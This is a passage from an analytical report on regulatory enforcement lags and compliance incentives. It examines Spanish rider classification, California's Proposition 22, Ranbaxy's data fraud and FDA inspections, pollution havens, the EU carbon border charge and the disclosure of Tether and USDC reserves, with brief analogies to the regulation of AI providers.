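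The European Commission also fined Glovo and Delivery Hero €329 million in June 2025 for sharing sensitive information and dividing up markets before they merged (Catalan News' *Glovo and parent company fined €329m for abusive practices* (2025)). That fine was larger than the total labour fines Glovo had accumulated by January 2023, but it did not concern how Glovo classified its riders.

Uber Eats was the last to change, agreeing on 27 October 2026 with Spain's two largest unions, CCOO and UGT, to end self-employed delivery. The agreement affected 4,286 riders, according to *UGT valora el acuerdo para la laboralización de autónomos en Uber Eats* (Ruiz Cercas, 2026). They were to become employees from 30 November. *Todos los repartidores de Uber Eats serán personal contratado* (elDiario.es, 2026) attributes the decision to inspections and a threatened lawsuit by the labour ministry. The riders'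 employers are two subcontractors, Quinde Crew and Closer Logistics, which already had more than 4,000 workers.

Uber will also pay €24.7 million to settle the dispute, according to Economía Digital's *Uber asume un pago de 24,7 millones para cerrar el conflicto* (2026). That is about €5,760 for each rider in the agreement, or roughly 13 months of employer contributions for a full-time rider on the 2024 minimum wage (about €5,300 a year). Many riders worked part-time, so the settlement is less lenient than this comparison suggests, but it was still modest for four years of using self-employed riders.

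### Flexibility and what riders want

The platforms' main defence is that riders like choosing when they work. Under Flex, a rider could ignore the app for a week, turn down any order without penalty and work for a rival the same evening. The Barcelona judge found it hard to imagine an employer granting that much freedom, and wrote that many riders prefer self-employment and know their own interests best.

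Spanish law partly supports this argument. An employment contract must set a minimum number of hours, so a platform can't simply hire a student as an employee who works whenever they like. According to the EU directive on platform work, most platform workers have another job or source of income. For someone who delivers on two evenings a week, the freedom to skip one may matter more than holiday pay.

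Pardo Gabaldón replies that a worker's preference can't decide the matter, because Spanish labour law doesn't let workers give up their rights and because people short of money may accept terms they wouldn't otherwise choose. He also doubts that Flex riders could really set their own prices, as the judge believed. Orive Cruz and Marin Lozano add that when a platform pays nothing for waiting, it takes on more riders than it needs. Each rider then gets fewer orders, and those who depend on the income have to accept the worst ones.

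Neither side has much evidence on the key question of whether riders would choose a job with paid waiting time or self-employment without it. Glovo's move to employing most of its riders doesn't show which they prefer, since they had to accept the new model to stay. A platform could provide this evidence by offering both and publishing how many riders chose each.

### California changes the rule instead

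California tried a similar rule, but ride and delivery apps did not reclassify their drivers. The state's AB5 law, in force from January 2020, treated a worker as an employee unless the hiring company could show, among other things, that the work was outside its usual business. In August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to reclassify their drivers, but an appeals court suspended the order.

Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other platforms spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that made their drivers independent contractors with some guaranteed benefits. About 59% of voters approved it in November 2020, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. The platforms got the rule changed ten months after it took effect, before it had cost them much. The campaign won them a permanent exemption for about the same amount as Glovo's labour fines had reached by early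 2023.

Proposition 22 guarantees drivers 120% of the local minimum wage, plus a payment per mile, for the time between accepting a job and finishing it, but nothing for waiting. A driver who is busy for 60% of an evening is therefore guaranteed only 72% of the minimum wage per hour online, before the mileage payment and tips. The platforms don't have to pay for waiting time, the cost that made employment expensive for Glovo.

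A company that hired its drivers in January 2020 to comply with California's AB5 would have paid for their waiting time for ten months, only for its rivals to be exempted from doing the same. It would have been in a worse position than Just Eat, because it could not hope that enforcement would eventually reach its rivals. AI companies also lobby over their own rules, as OpenAI did when it asked for protection from state laws, so a firm that complies early has to consider that such lobbying may succeed.

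### The European directive

The EU has taken Spain's approach rather than California's. Directive 2024/2831 on platform work requires every member state to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts point to control and direction by the platform, unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems monitor them and make decisions about them, and to have people oversee those systems. These duties may matter as much as the contract to an employee who wants to know why an app stopped offering work.

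The directive covers much more than Spain's Rider Law, which applies only to delivery. Courts have had to rule on other platforms case by case. In January 2024 a Madrid court ruled that 3,688 drivers for Amazon Flex, Amazon's parcel delivery app, were employees, and in February 2025 a Catalan court ruled the same for 505 cleaners on the platform Clintu. Inspectors moved 47,143 falsely self-employed workers in all industries into employee status in 2025, the most since 2018 (Qué!'s *Trabajo regularizó 47.200 falsos autónomos en 2025* (2026)).

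Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Spain already had a working model for delivery, but it opened its public consultation on extending the presumption of employment to all digital platforms, including those for domestic work, only in August, according to RTVE's *Trabajo lanza una consulta pública* (2026). The European Commission will need some time to establish which governments met the deadline. It can take late ones to the EU's Court of Justice, but such cases usually last years, and in the meantime platforms in those countries can go on using self-employed workers as before.

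## Offshoring: drug factories and polluting plants

Glovo could not move its riders abroad because its customers were in Spain, but a drug maker or a steelworks can move production to a country with weaker checks and ship the goods back. In generic drugs, this helped plants that kept poor records, because buyers can't tell a well-made pill from a badly made one. Economists have measured how firms in polluting industries responded to the rules, and much less production moved than people had feared.

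### Why cheap pills reward poor records

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug. Since the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, companies have been able to sell generics in the United States without repeating the original clinical trials. Instead, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its copy delivers the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood (bioequivalence) and that its factory can make the drug reliably. Most of the evidence comes from the company's own records.

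According to Eban's *Dirty medicine* (2013), the first company to challenge a patent successfully gets six months of exclusive sales, when it can charge up to 80% of the brand's price. Once other makers enter, the price drops to about 5% of the brand's.

Suppose a brand-name pill sells for $1, and a generic copy costs 4 cents to make in a careful factory and 3 cents in a careless one. The first company to file gets an exclusive period, when the copy sells for 80 cents. The careful maker then earns 76 cents a pill and the careless one 77, so lower production costs add little to profit, but filing first is very valuable. Once the price falls to 5 cents, the careful maker earns 1 cent a pill and the careless one 2. Skipping tests and records therefore saves valuable time before filing and later doubles the profit per pill.

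Ball (2025), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, argues that almost nobody in the supply chain, from insurers to pharmacists, can tell a good generic from a poor one, so makers compete on cost alone. Akerlof's used-car buyers have the same problem, but they eventually discover a bad car, while a patient whose blood pressure stays high will probably blame the illness rather than the drug. Indian drug makers told the FDA that margins on many essential generics are thin or nonexistent, which leaves little to spend on quality.

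Careful record-keeping takes a lot of work. Staff at a New Jersey testing laboratory that Eban visited wrote results in black ink and checked them in red. The laboratory banned correction fluid so that nobody could hide a figure.

### Three months to prepare

Inspectors are supposed to check what buyers can't see. The FDA usually arrives at American plants unannounced, but foreign plants have had up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) lists the agency's reasons for giving notice, including visas, translators, staff safety and the high cost of a wasted trip. Eban reports that foreign inspections could last less than a week, compared with up to six weeks in the US. RAPS, a society for regulatory staff, reports that a congressional auditor worried that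 inspectors relied on interpreters provided by the plant.

In 2009, American regulators inspected 11% of foreign plants and 40% of domestic ones. That gap has since closed. *Drug Safety* (2024), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports 212 inspections in fiscal 2023 among the 592 plants subject to inspection in India. That is 36 inspections per 100 plants, compared with 22 in the United States and 18 in China. By then, at least for India, the advance notice was a bigger difference than the frequency of inspections.

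A plant with 12 weeks' warning of an inspection can clean up, make repairs and, if its managers are dishonest, fabricate missing records. To deceive inspectors, an American plant would need convincing false records ready every day, which might cost nearly as much as keeping real ones.

### Ranbaxy's data

Ranbaxy Laboratories, then India's largest drug maker, was the first foreign generics manufacturer to sell in the United States. In August 2004 its head of research, Raj Kumar, learned that the World Health Organization had found apparently copied test results at a contractor. He asked Dinesh Thakur, an engineer, to compare the company's data with what it had told regulators.

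Thakur's team had enough for a first report after ten days. Of 163 products that Brazil had approved since 2000, Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight. Kumar told a board committee that the company had fabricated some of the data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries, and he resigned within two days.

In the American market, the fraud mostly saved time. The FDA required three large trial batches to show that a factory could scale up. Ranbaxy sometimes tested much smaller laboratory batches and described them as the large ones, and sometimes tested the brand-name drug in place of its own copy. Both tricks let it apply sooner, at a time when companies camped in the FDA's car park to file first.

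Thakur left in April 2005 and wrote to regulators that August. The FDA found the information credible and ordered inspections but, as usual, told Ranbaxy almost three months ahead. In January 2006 Thakur passed on a warning from former colleagues that senior managers were staying at the plants to produce documents. When inspectors reached the Paonta Sahib plant in February, they still found that staff routinely threw away raw data and the chambers for testing how drugs age held samples with no logbooks.

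The same plant had passed an inspection in December 2004. Ranbaxy had plenty of warning before the second inspection and still failed, so the inside information probably mattered more than the advance notice did. Inspectors had a right to examine the plant, but they learned very little until an insider told them where to look.

| Date | Action by the authorities | What Ranbaxy could still do |
|---|---|---|
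| June 2006 | The FDA stops considering new drugs from Paonta Sahib | Sell everything already approved, and apply from other plants |
| September 2008 | The FDA bars imports of 30 drugs from two plants | Sell stock already in American pharmacies |
| February 2009 | The FDA makes Ranbaxy prove that data from Paonta Sahib are genuine | Sell drugs from other plants |
| November 2011 | The FDA approves Ranbaxy's generic Lipitor | Sell it with six months' exclusivity |
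| January 2012 | A court-backed agreement bars drugs from several Indian plants and requires independent audits | Sell drugs from its other plants, including Lipitor |
| May 2013 | Ranbaxy pleads guilty and agrees to pay $500 million | Stay in the American market |

The settlement covered 26 products that Ranbaxy made at various times between April 2003 and September 2010, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. The first sanction that stopped sales came about 65 months after the conduct began. Eban found evidence of misconduct well into 2009, so the enforcement lag was probably longer. The January 2012 agreement came 105 months after the conduct began, a lag nearly as long as Glovo's nine years.

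The FDA says it acted appropriately on the evidence it had. In spring 2006, one of its officials told Thakur that the agency was under heavy pressure to approve Ranbaxy's copy of a cholesterol drug as soon as the patent expired. Of the 30 drugs the FDA barred in 2008, it had approved 11 after Thakur first contacted the agency.

### What Ranbaxy earned and what it paid

Lipitor, Pfizer's cholesterol drug, was the world's best-selling medicine, with sales of $12.7 billion in 2007. Ranbaxy was the first to challenge its patents, and Knobbe's *Ranbaxy and Pfizer settle Lipitor litigation worldwide* reports that the settlement let Ranbaxy sell its version from 30 November 2011, with 180 days of exclusivity. Ranbaxy had planned to make the drug at an Indian plant that the FDA later blacklisted, but the agency let it switch to an American one.

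Eban reports that the launch brought in $600 million in six months. *Ranbaxy Posts Loss, Sees Strong Base Business*, from the Indian investor magazine DSIJ, puts Ranbaxy's share of the Lipitor market at 32% after a month and 42% by February 2012.

Ranbaxy's 2013 payment included a $150 million criminal fine and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*, 2013). The company had set the money aside in December 2011, during its first weeks of selling generic Lipitor (Reuters, *Ranbaxy pleads guilty, to pay $500 mln in US settlement*, 2013). That charge led to a quarterly loss of $607 million, although sales rose 79% (Pharmaceutical Processing World, *Ranbaxy Posts Fourth-Quarter Loss on Legal Charge*, 2012). In the next quarter, Ranbaxy made a profit of 12.47 billion rupees (The Pharma Letter, *Ranbaxy sales rocket 55%, net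 rises four-fold*, 2012), or roughly $250 million. This was half the penalty, though some of the profit came from exchange rates.

The penalty looks smaller when compared with sales over a longer period. European Pharmaceutical Review reports North American sales of $791 million for 2011, up 18%, which implies about $670 million for 2010. American sales passed $1 billion in 2012. Ranbaxy's $500 million penalty was about a fifth of the roughly $2.5 billion it sold over those three years, and the conduct lasted seven years. The delay before payment also reduced the penalty's value. At an interest rate of 10%, $500 million in May 2013 was worth about $270 million at the end of 2006, midway through the conduct.

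But profit from Lipitor alone would have covered the penalty only if Ranbaxy had kept 83 cents of every dollar of sales, and it was sharing the revenue with Teva, a rival. The import ban and the freeze on new applications also cost it money. No one showed that the Lipitor pills from the American factory were part of the fraud, though Ranbaxy had to recall 41 lots after finding glass particles in them. So it is hard to say whether the fraud was profitable overall, but it didn't ruin the company, which was the fourth-fastest-growing drug firm in the United States at the end of 2012.

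It paid very well for the owners. Malvinder Singh, chief executive since 2006, and his brother agreed to sell their 34% stake to the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo for $2 billion in June 2008, three months before the import ban. Daiichi Sankyo's shareholders then bore most of the cost, much as Bank of America paid for Countrywide's loans. Prosecutors charged no executives.

Nobody has measured what careful rivals lost. The exclusivity rule suggests they could have lost a lot, because a company that ran its three batches properly and filed a week later would have missed the six months of sales at 80% of the brand's price. A fine on Ranbaxy years later doesn't compensate that company. Buyers also did little to punish Ranbaxy. *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'* (Eban, 2013) reports that, according to a company insider, the US Department of Veterans Affairs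 had recently signed a large contract for Ranbaxy's generic Lipitor, after the recall.

### Drugs from India and drugs from America

Ranbaxy was a single, particularly bad company. Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, tested more widely whether the place of manufacture matters. The FDA keeps confidential which factory makes a drug, so they worked it out from the plant identifiers on drug labels. They then matched drugs with the same active ingredient, form (such as a tablet) and method of administration, and linked each to adverse event reports in the FDA's database.

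Generics from India had a 54% higher rate of serious adverse events, such as hospitalisation, disability and death, than matching generics from the United States, after adjusting for sales volume (Becker's Hospital Review's *Generic drugs from India linked to more severe adverse events*). Ball, who worked on the study, says the difference was greatest among older drugs, which have the lowest prices. We would expect this from the example of the 5-cent pill.

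Anyone can report an adverse event without establishing that the drug caused it. Ball replies that random errors in the reports would make a difference between countries harder to see rather than create one. Ball is right about random errors, and patients seldom know where their pills come from, so prejudice against Indian drugs can't explain much. But the errors may not be random. If Indian makers sell more to hospitals or insurers with sicker patients, their drugs would attract more reports without being worse. The 54% is also an average and, as The South First points out, it doesn't mean that most Indian drugs are poor.

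The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large companies, answered that both countries' plants meet the same standards and that Indian ones face more scrutiny because they supply so many markets (Deccan Herald's *Indian generic drugs meet global standards*). But frequent inspections are weak reassurance. Ranbaxy reported 42 inspections by 18 agencies in 2011, and a few weeks later signed the agreement that barred drugs from several of its plants.

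### Inspections without notice

In March 2022 the FDA began a trial of unannounced inspections in India and China. Some plants get at least eight weeks' notice, while others get 72 hours or less, sometimes under an hour. A working paper by Ball and colleagues compared unannounced inspections of Indian plants with earlier announced inspections of the same plants. The odds of the worst result, a finding serious enough for official action, were nearly 250% higher in the unannounced inspections.

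In fiscal 2019, 13% of all FDA drug inspections ended with that result. If a plant starts with a 13% chance of that result, raising the odds 3.5 times brings the chance to about 34%. Advance notice would then have hidden more than half of the serious failures. But some of the rise may have other causes. GAO reports that, for safety, the FDA sent two investigators on each unannounced trial visit, when most earlier visits had only one, and two people find more problems than one person does. The visits also followed a long pandemic pause, during which some plants may have got worse.

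On 6 May 2025 the FDA said it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants generally, and its commissioner called the old practice of giving them advance notice a "double standard". Even with that notice, inspectors had found serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as in the United States. The agency carried out more unannounced drug inspections in India and China in fiscal 2026 than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

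Staff shortages limit how far this can go. In June 2024, four of the seven investigator posts in the FDA's India office were vacant, as were seven of nine in China. From October 2021 to June 2024, the agency hired 105 investigators for its main pool and lost the same number. In October 2025 it had 20 specialists in foreign drug inspections, and Sweeney said the trial was about 61% complete after three and a half years. She also told a conference that the agency couldn't manage routine visits every two years (RAPS).

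Inspectors also can't visit a factory they don't know about. In July 2026 the FDA proposed a rule to close a loophole that lets foreign makers of raw drug materials remain unknown to the agency (Hagstrom and Mizell (2026), in *FDA moves to expose hidden foreign drug factories*).

Ball also proposes printing the country of manufacture and a quality rating of up to five stars on the label, so that buyers can see what the FDA knows. In an experiment with thousands of consumers and pharmacists, people preferred a five-star drug from India or China to a three-star one from the United States or Canada. The participants weren't making real purchases, but their choices suggest that buyers would reward careful factories if they could identify them.

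### Clean-air rules and American multinationals

Pollution is easier to study, because governments know roughly what their rules cost and firms don't hide where their plants are. The pollution haven hypothesis is that dirty industry will move to countries with lax rules. Early studies mostly found no sign of this, partly because they compared countries at a single point in time. A country with strict rules may also have good ports, skilled workers and rich customers, which attract the factories that the rules push away.

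*US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) avoided this problem by following American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. The Clean Air Act amendments imposed stricter rules on polluting plants in counties that failed to meet national air standards, so two similar firms could face very different rules depending on where their plants were. The regulated firms increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by about 9%. They did not favour developing countries, where one would expect the weakest rules.

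For a firm with a fifth of its assets abroad, a 5.3% increase in foreign assets equals about 1% of its total assets. The response was small, which probably explains why cruder comparisons missed it.

Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, looked at trade instead. They compared 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986 and found that net imports from Canada and Mexico grew most where pollution control costs had risen most. For the average industry, pollution rules accounted for about a tenth of the growth in trade. They also showed that earlier work had gone wrong because, when the dirtiest part of an industry moves abroad, the average compliance cost of the remaining plants falls, so the industry seems to have low costs and rising imports.

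Since 2005, the EU has required large emitters to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that this changed trade in European manufactured goods. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022) examined 1,122 companies' emissions from 2007 to 2014 and found no shift from Europe to the rest of the world, even among energy-intensive firms.

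These results come from a time when the rule cost very little. A permit cost less than €10 for most of 2012 to 2017, and industries exposed to foreign competition got most of their permits free. A tonne of steel from a blast furnace releases about two tonnes of carbon dioxide and sells for perhaps €600. If the maker had to buy every permit, this would add about 2% to the price of the steel at €7 a permit and about 25% at €75. We can't tell from studies of the years when permits were cheap how many steelworks would stay at the higher price.

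### Why few plants moved

For most factories, pollution control is a small expense. American manufacturers spent about $21 billion operating their pollution controls in 2005, roughly 0.4% of the value of their shipments. Differences in wage, energy and transport costs are usually much larger.

Factories are also expensive to replace. Suppose a plant sells €100 million of goods a year and spends €2 million on compliance. A replacement abroad costs €150 million, or €15 million a year at 10% interest. Even if the foreign country had no rules and shipping were free, the move would pay only if compliance at home cost more than 15% of sales.

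That calculation changes when the old plant wears out, because the owner has to build somewhere anyway. Becker and Henderson (2000) found that in American counties with tougher air rules, the number of new plants in polluting industries fell by 26% to 45%. Owners could reach the same customers from the next county, so they lost little by building there. A regulator who counts only closures would miss the plants that were built elsewhere.

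The first half of this argument applies to AI providers better than the second. Logs and monitoring cost them little too, but their customers can often switch models much faster than a steel company can build a furnace, so even a small cost could lead some customers to leave.

### Charging at the border

The EU is now withdrawing the free permits, which would expose its steelmakers to rivals who pay nothing for carbon. To offset this, it introduced the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which has applied in full since January 2026 after two years of reporting without payment. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers of more than 50 tonnes a year need authorisation and must buy certificates for the emissions from producing their goods, at a price that follows that of the EU's own permits. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale in February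 2027.

The charge on a tonne of goods is roughly

(E − f × B) × P − C,

where E is the carbon dioxide released in making it, B is the benchmark the EU uses to hand out free permits, f is the share of those permits that European makers still get, P is the price of a certificate, and C is any carbon price the maker has already paid at home. The share f is 97.5% in 2026, 51.5% in 2030 and zero from 2034. With a price of €75, a benchmark of 1.4 tonnes and no carbon price abroad, an importer of steel would pay:

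| Emissions per tonne of steel | 2026 | 2030 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 tonnes (at the benchmark) | €3 | €51 | €105 |
| 2.0 tonnes | €48 | €96 | €150 |

A European steelmaker with the same emissions pays the same charge, so moving production abroad no longer avoids it. The scheme doesn't help that steelmaker when it sells outside Europe, where its rivals still pay nothing.

The charge depends on E, which the foreign factory must measure and an independent verifier must check. An importer without verified figures must use default values, which the EU sets high, so a factory that keeps no records pays more than a clean one with good records. Ranbaxy faced the opposite incentive for years, because the FDA had to prove fraud before it could block a drug. In 2009 the agency reversed the burden of proof, but only for one Ranbaxy plant.

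### What a border charge for AI would have to measure

The EU's AI Act already covers foreign providers that sell in Europe, so a border charge would be useful only where the authorities can't enforce the Act. To set the charge, they would need an equivalent of E, the accountability overhead the foreign provider avoided on each unit it sold.

The charge could be set per token. If logging and monitoring cost 6 cents per million tokens, as estimated earlier, a company that buys a billion tokens a month from a careless provider would owe only $60 a month, and collecting it could easily cost more. Documentation and testing are fixed costs, so officials would have to divide them by the provider's sales, which it might not report honestly.

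They would also have to give credit for what the provider spends at home, as the carbon charge does. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory releases it, so the EU can subtract a carbon price paid in another country. Accountability overhead isn't interchangeable in that way, because a Chinese developer may spend a lot on its government's security assessment without giving a European customer any way to find out why a model leaked data.

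A charge on developers would mostly miss open-weight models, because companies such as Airbnb use them without buying anything from the developer. A charge on the company that runs the model would cover them, but that company may keep excellent logs.

The charge can keep a careful provider from losing out to a careless one, but if there is no log, someone the service harmed still can't find out what happened. The drug inspectors' approach of making market access conditional on inspection at short notice fits that purpose better. The FDA can act against a foreign plant that delays or refuses an inspection, and an AI regulator could do the same with a provider that won't produce its records, as long as it can stop the provider's sales.

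## Stablecoins: Tether and USDC

A stablecoin is a digital coin that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The issuer keeps reserves, such as cash and government debt, to pay holders who want their money back. For years, Tether's customers couldn't check its reserves, just as Ranbaxy's customers couldn't check its test results.

The two largest stablecoins are Tether's USDT, which dates from 2014, and USDC, which the American company Circle has issued since 2018. Each is supposed to be worth a dollar, and people use both to trade cryptocurrencies and to move money abroad. The two products are very similar, and for years the main difference was that outsiders could learn much more about Circle's reserves than about Tether's. USDT is still more than twice as big as USDC, but USDC gained share in almost every year. Its one large loss of share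 came in 2023, after Circle told holders that some of USDC's reserves were stuck in a failed bank.

### Market share since 2019

Anyone can count the coins, because both companies issue them on public blockchains. Liberty Street Economics' *Stablecoins and (Non)Crypto Shocks* (2026), a New York Fed blog post, puts the value of all dollar stablecoins at about $308 billion in July 2026, and the two largest account for more than 80% of that. The year-end figures below are approximate, and data services differ by a percentage point or two because they count different small coins. The last row is from EconoTimes' *Dollar Stablecoin Supply Falls $14.86 Billion Over 30 Days* (2026).

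| Date | USDT, $ billion | USDC, $ billion | USDT's share of all stablecoins | USDC's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 4 | 0.5 | 80% | 10% |
| End of 2020 | 21 | 4 | 75% | 14% |
| End of 2021 | 78 | 42 | 47% | 25% |
| End of 2022 | 66 | 45 | 48% | 32% |
| End of 2023 | 92 | 24 | 70% | 19% |
| End of 2024 | 137 | 44 | 67% | 21% |
| End of 2025 | 186 | 75 | 61% | 25% |
| 12 November 2026 | 176 | 70 | 61% | 24% |

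Tether lost share fastest in 2020 and 2021, when outsiders still knew little about its reserves, though it still grew enormously because the whole market did. USDC's share rose from 10% to 32% in three years, which would be unlikely if opacity reliably won customers. Tether's four-year head start and USDC's backing from Coinbase, the largest American exchange, also affected these shares, so the table can't isolate the effect of auditability.

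### Two penalties in 2021

In April 2019 New York's attorney general accused Bitfinex, a crypto exchange affiliated with Tether, of secretly using Tether's funds to cover an $850 million loss. The companies settled for $18.5 million in February 2021 and admitted no wrongdoing, according to The Block's *Bitfinex, Tether settle with New York's Attorney General for $18.5 million* (2021). The settlement also required Tether to publish a quarterly breakdown of the assets behind its coins for two years and say whether any of the loans among them were to affiliates, according to the law firm Hunton.

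That October the CFTC (2021), the American regulator of commodity trading, fined Tether $41 million. Tether had claimed since 2014 that dollars or other ordinary currency fully backed every coin. In a 26-month sample from 2016 to 2018, the CFTC found that this was true on only 27.6% of days. Third parties held some of the money, in at least 29 cases without a written agreement. Tether had also promised regular professional audits but never completed one. Instead it hired an accounting firm to review the reserves on a date that Tether chose in advance. Advance notice helped Tether, much as it helped drug plants in India, because Bitfinex was able to move more than $382 million into Tether's account before the review.

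Fortune (2021) adds that Tether tracked its reserves by hand until at least 2018, and that it neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The two penalties total $59.5 million, which Tether now earns in a little over two days, based on its reported net profit of more than $10 billion for 2025. But this comparison is unfair to the regulators, because the false claims that the CFTC listed ended in February 2019, when Tether was far smaller. At 2% interest, the $4 billion of reserves behind its coins at the end of 2019 would have earned about $80 million a year, so the penalties would have taken about nine months of that income. They were reasonable for a company of that size but trivial for Tether by the time it paid them, since it had nearly 20 times as many coins outstanding by the end of 2021.

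The enforcement lag was almost 57 months, from the earliest false claim in the CFTC's order, in June 2016, to the New York settlement that made Tether publish what it held.

Tether's customers did react to doubts about its reserves. In *Public information and stablecoin runs*, Ahmed, Aldasoro and Duley (2024) studied the months in 2018 when such doubts spread. Using other coins and market prices, they estimated that USDT's price strayed about nine times as far from a dollar as it would have without the doubts. The price recovered while the reserves remained unaudited, which suggests that the doubts did not last.

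### The run on USDC

Depositors pulled more than $40 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and regulators closed it on Friday 10 March 2023. Circle had named the bank in its latest reserve report as one of those holding USDC's $9.88 billion of cash, but had not said how much it held there, according to *Circle reveals it has $3.3 billion stuck at Silicon Valley Bank* (Schwartz, 2023).

*In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, reconstructs the weekend hour by hour. Holders began redeeming large amounts of USDC for dollars soon after the bank closed. Redemptions peaked shortly before Circle announced, at about 10 p.m., that $3.3 billion, around 8% of its reserves, was stuck at the bank. Circle then almost stopped redeeming coins, because banks don't move money at weekends. Anyone who wanted to get out of USDC had to sell to another trader,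 and the price fell as low as 86 cents. On Sunday evening the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits. USDC was back at a dollar on Monday, when Circle resumed redemptions, and by Wednesday Circle had redeemed $3.8 billion of coins and issued $0.8 billion of new ones.

If $3.3 billion was 8% of the reserves, the total was about $41 billion. If Circle had lost the whole deposit, the reserves would still have covered 92 cents per coin. The price fell six cents below that, so the possible loss doesn't fully explain the drop. Some holders needed cash before Monday, and others probably feared that whoever redeemed last would get the least. That fear was reasonable because Circle had only $0.34 billion in equity at the end of that year, about a tenth of the deposit.

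USDT rose slightly above a dollar that weekend as traders moved to coins they thought were safe. Over 2023, the amount of USDT outstanding grew by $26 billion, while the amount of USDC fell by $20 billion.

The run doesn't explain all of that. In February 2023 New York's financial regulator had ordered Paxos to stop issuing BUSD, the third-largest stablecoin, which shrank by about $15 billion over the year. USDC and BUSD together lost more than Tether gained, so some holders must have left these coins without moving to Tether. Interest rates had also risen to about 5%, which gave holders a good reason to move their money from coins that pay no interest into government debt.

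### Disclosure or exposure?

Moneyness (2023), a blog about money, argues that Circle suffered for its openness. Neither Tether nor Paxos disclosed where it banked, so nobody had grounds to question them. The blog concludes that the run would probably never have happened if Circle had been equally opaque.

The order of events supports only part of this. Redemptions peaked before Circle gave the $3.3 billion figure, so that announcement can't have started the run. Holders knew the bank's name but not how much Circle kept there. For all they could tell, it was the whole $9.88 billion, or 24% of the reserves, when the actual amount was a third of that $9.88 billion. Circle had disclosed enough to frighten people without showing them how limited the damage was. The price also recovered once the government guaranteed the deposits, although everything Circle had disclosed was still public.

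USDC holders ran because Circle had money at Silicon Valley Bank, which they knew because Circle had disclosed it. An issuer with the same deposit but no published list of banks might have lost no holders. Tether said it had no money at the bank, but outsiders could not check.

Silence would have protected Circle's customers only because a rescue came. Suppose the $3.3 billion had been lost for good, Circle had said nothing, and half of the holders had redeemed their coins at a dollar each. The remaining holders would have borne the whole loss, with about $17.2 billion backing $20.5 billion of coins, or 84 cents per coin.

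Ahmed and colleagues' model gives a more general answer: transparency makes a run more likely if holders already doubt the reserves or can redeem cheaply, and less likely if they start out confident or redeeming is expensive. The issuer fails if too many holders redeem, so each holder, with an imperfect idea of what the reserves are worth, must guess what the others will do. Public information tells everyone the same thing at the same time, which helps them act together. Openness about good reserves therefore helps an issuer in ordinary times but becomes dangerous once something has gone wrong. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, a smaller coin called Dai kept closer to a dollar after it added USDC to its reserves in 2020, with deviations 33% to 91% smaller than they would otherwise have been.

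Circle's critics could at least see how it then changed its reserves. By April 2023 it held more than 90% of its cash at the world's largest banks, and its main reserve fund moved heavily into very short-term loans, according to Liberty Street Economics.

An AI provider that reports a security failure should lose customers more slowly than Circle did. A stablecoin holder has a reason to leave simply because others are leaving, while a company that uses Claude loses nothing when another company switches to a rival. But the comparison with rivals that don't report failures would be just as unfair, because customers might move to a provider that had suffered the same failure and kept quiet. Requiring every large developer to report incidents, as California does, reduces that risk because customers can then infer less from the fact that a provider reported one.

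### Europe's exchanges drop Tether

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has required issuers of dollar stablecoins to hold an authorisation since 30 June 2024. Circle obtained one for USDC, but Tether did not apply.

Apart from any wish to avoid scrutiny, Tether had an argument that MiCA's rules could make an issuer's reserves riskier while making the issuer easier to check. MiCA requires issuers to keep at least 30% of their reserves in bank deposits, according to Ledger Insights' *Rigid stablecoin reserve rules can increase default risk, BIS paper finds*, which is more than the 24% that Circle had in banks when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

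Exchanges then removed USDT for customers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Coinbase did so in December 2024, Bitstamp in January 2025, Gemini in February, and Kraken and Binance on 31 March. KuCoin, Gate and HTX followed in May.

Borri and Shakhnov (2026), in *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?*, measured how trading on 14 exchanges changed between the 15 days before 1 April 2025 and the 15 days after. They compared the four exchanges that draw more than a tenth of their visitors from the EU with ten that serve the rest of the world.

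| | Change around 1 April 2025 |
|---|---|
| USDC's share of USDT and USDC trading, four EU-facing exchanges relative to the others | up about 6 points, from about 46% |
| USDT trading volume, same comparison | down about 20% |
| USDC trading volume, same comparison | up about 4%, not statistically significant |
| USDC's share on all 14 exchanges together | 17.70% to 18.24% |

USDC's share rose on the EU-facing exchanges mainly because people there traded less USDT. At least in the first two weeks, the rule reduced USDT trading but moved few of those traders to USDC, the authorised rival. The EU-facing exchanges handle only about 9% of the sample's trading, so a six-point shift there would move USDC's share of the whole sample by about half a point. That share did move by about this much, though a change that small could easily be chance.

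Even the local effect is somewhat fragile. When Borri and Shakhnov used the actual date each exchange dropped USDT, where available, the effect roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant. Some traders may have moved before April, which would make the main estimate too low. The ten global exchanges also include Binance, even though it dropped USDT for Europeans too.

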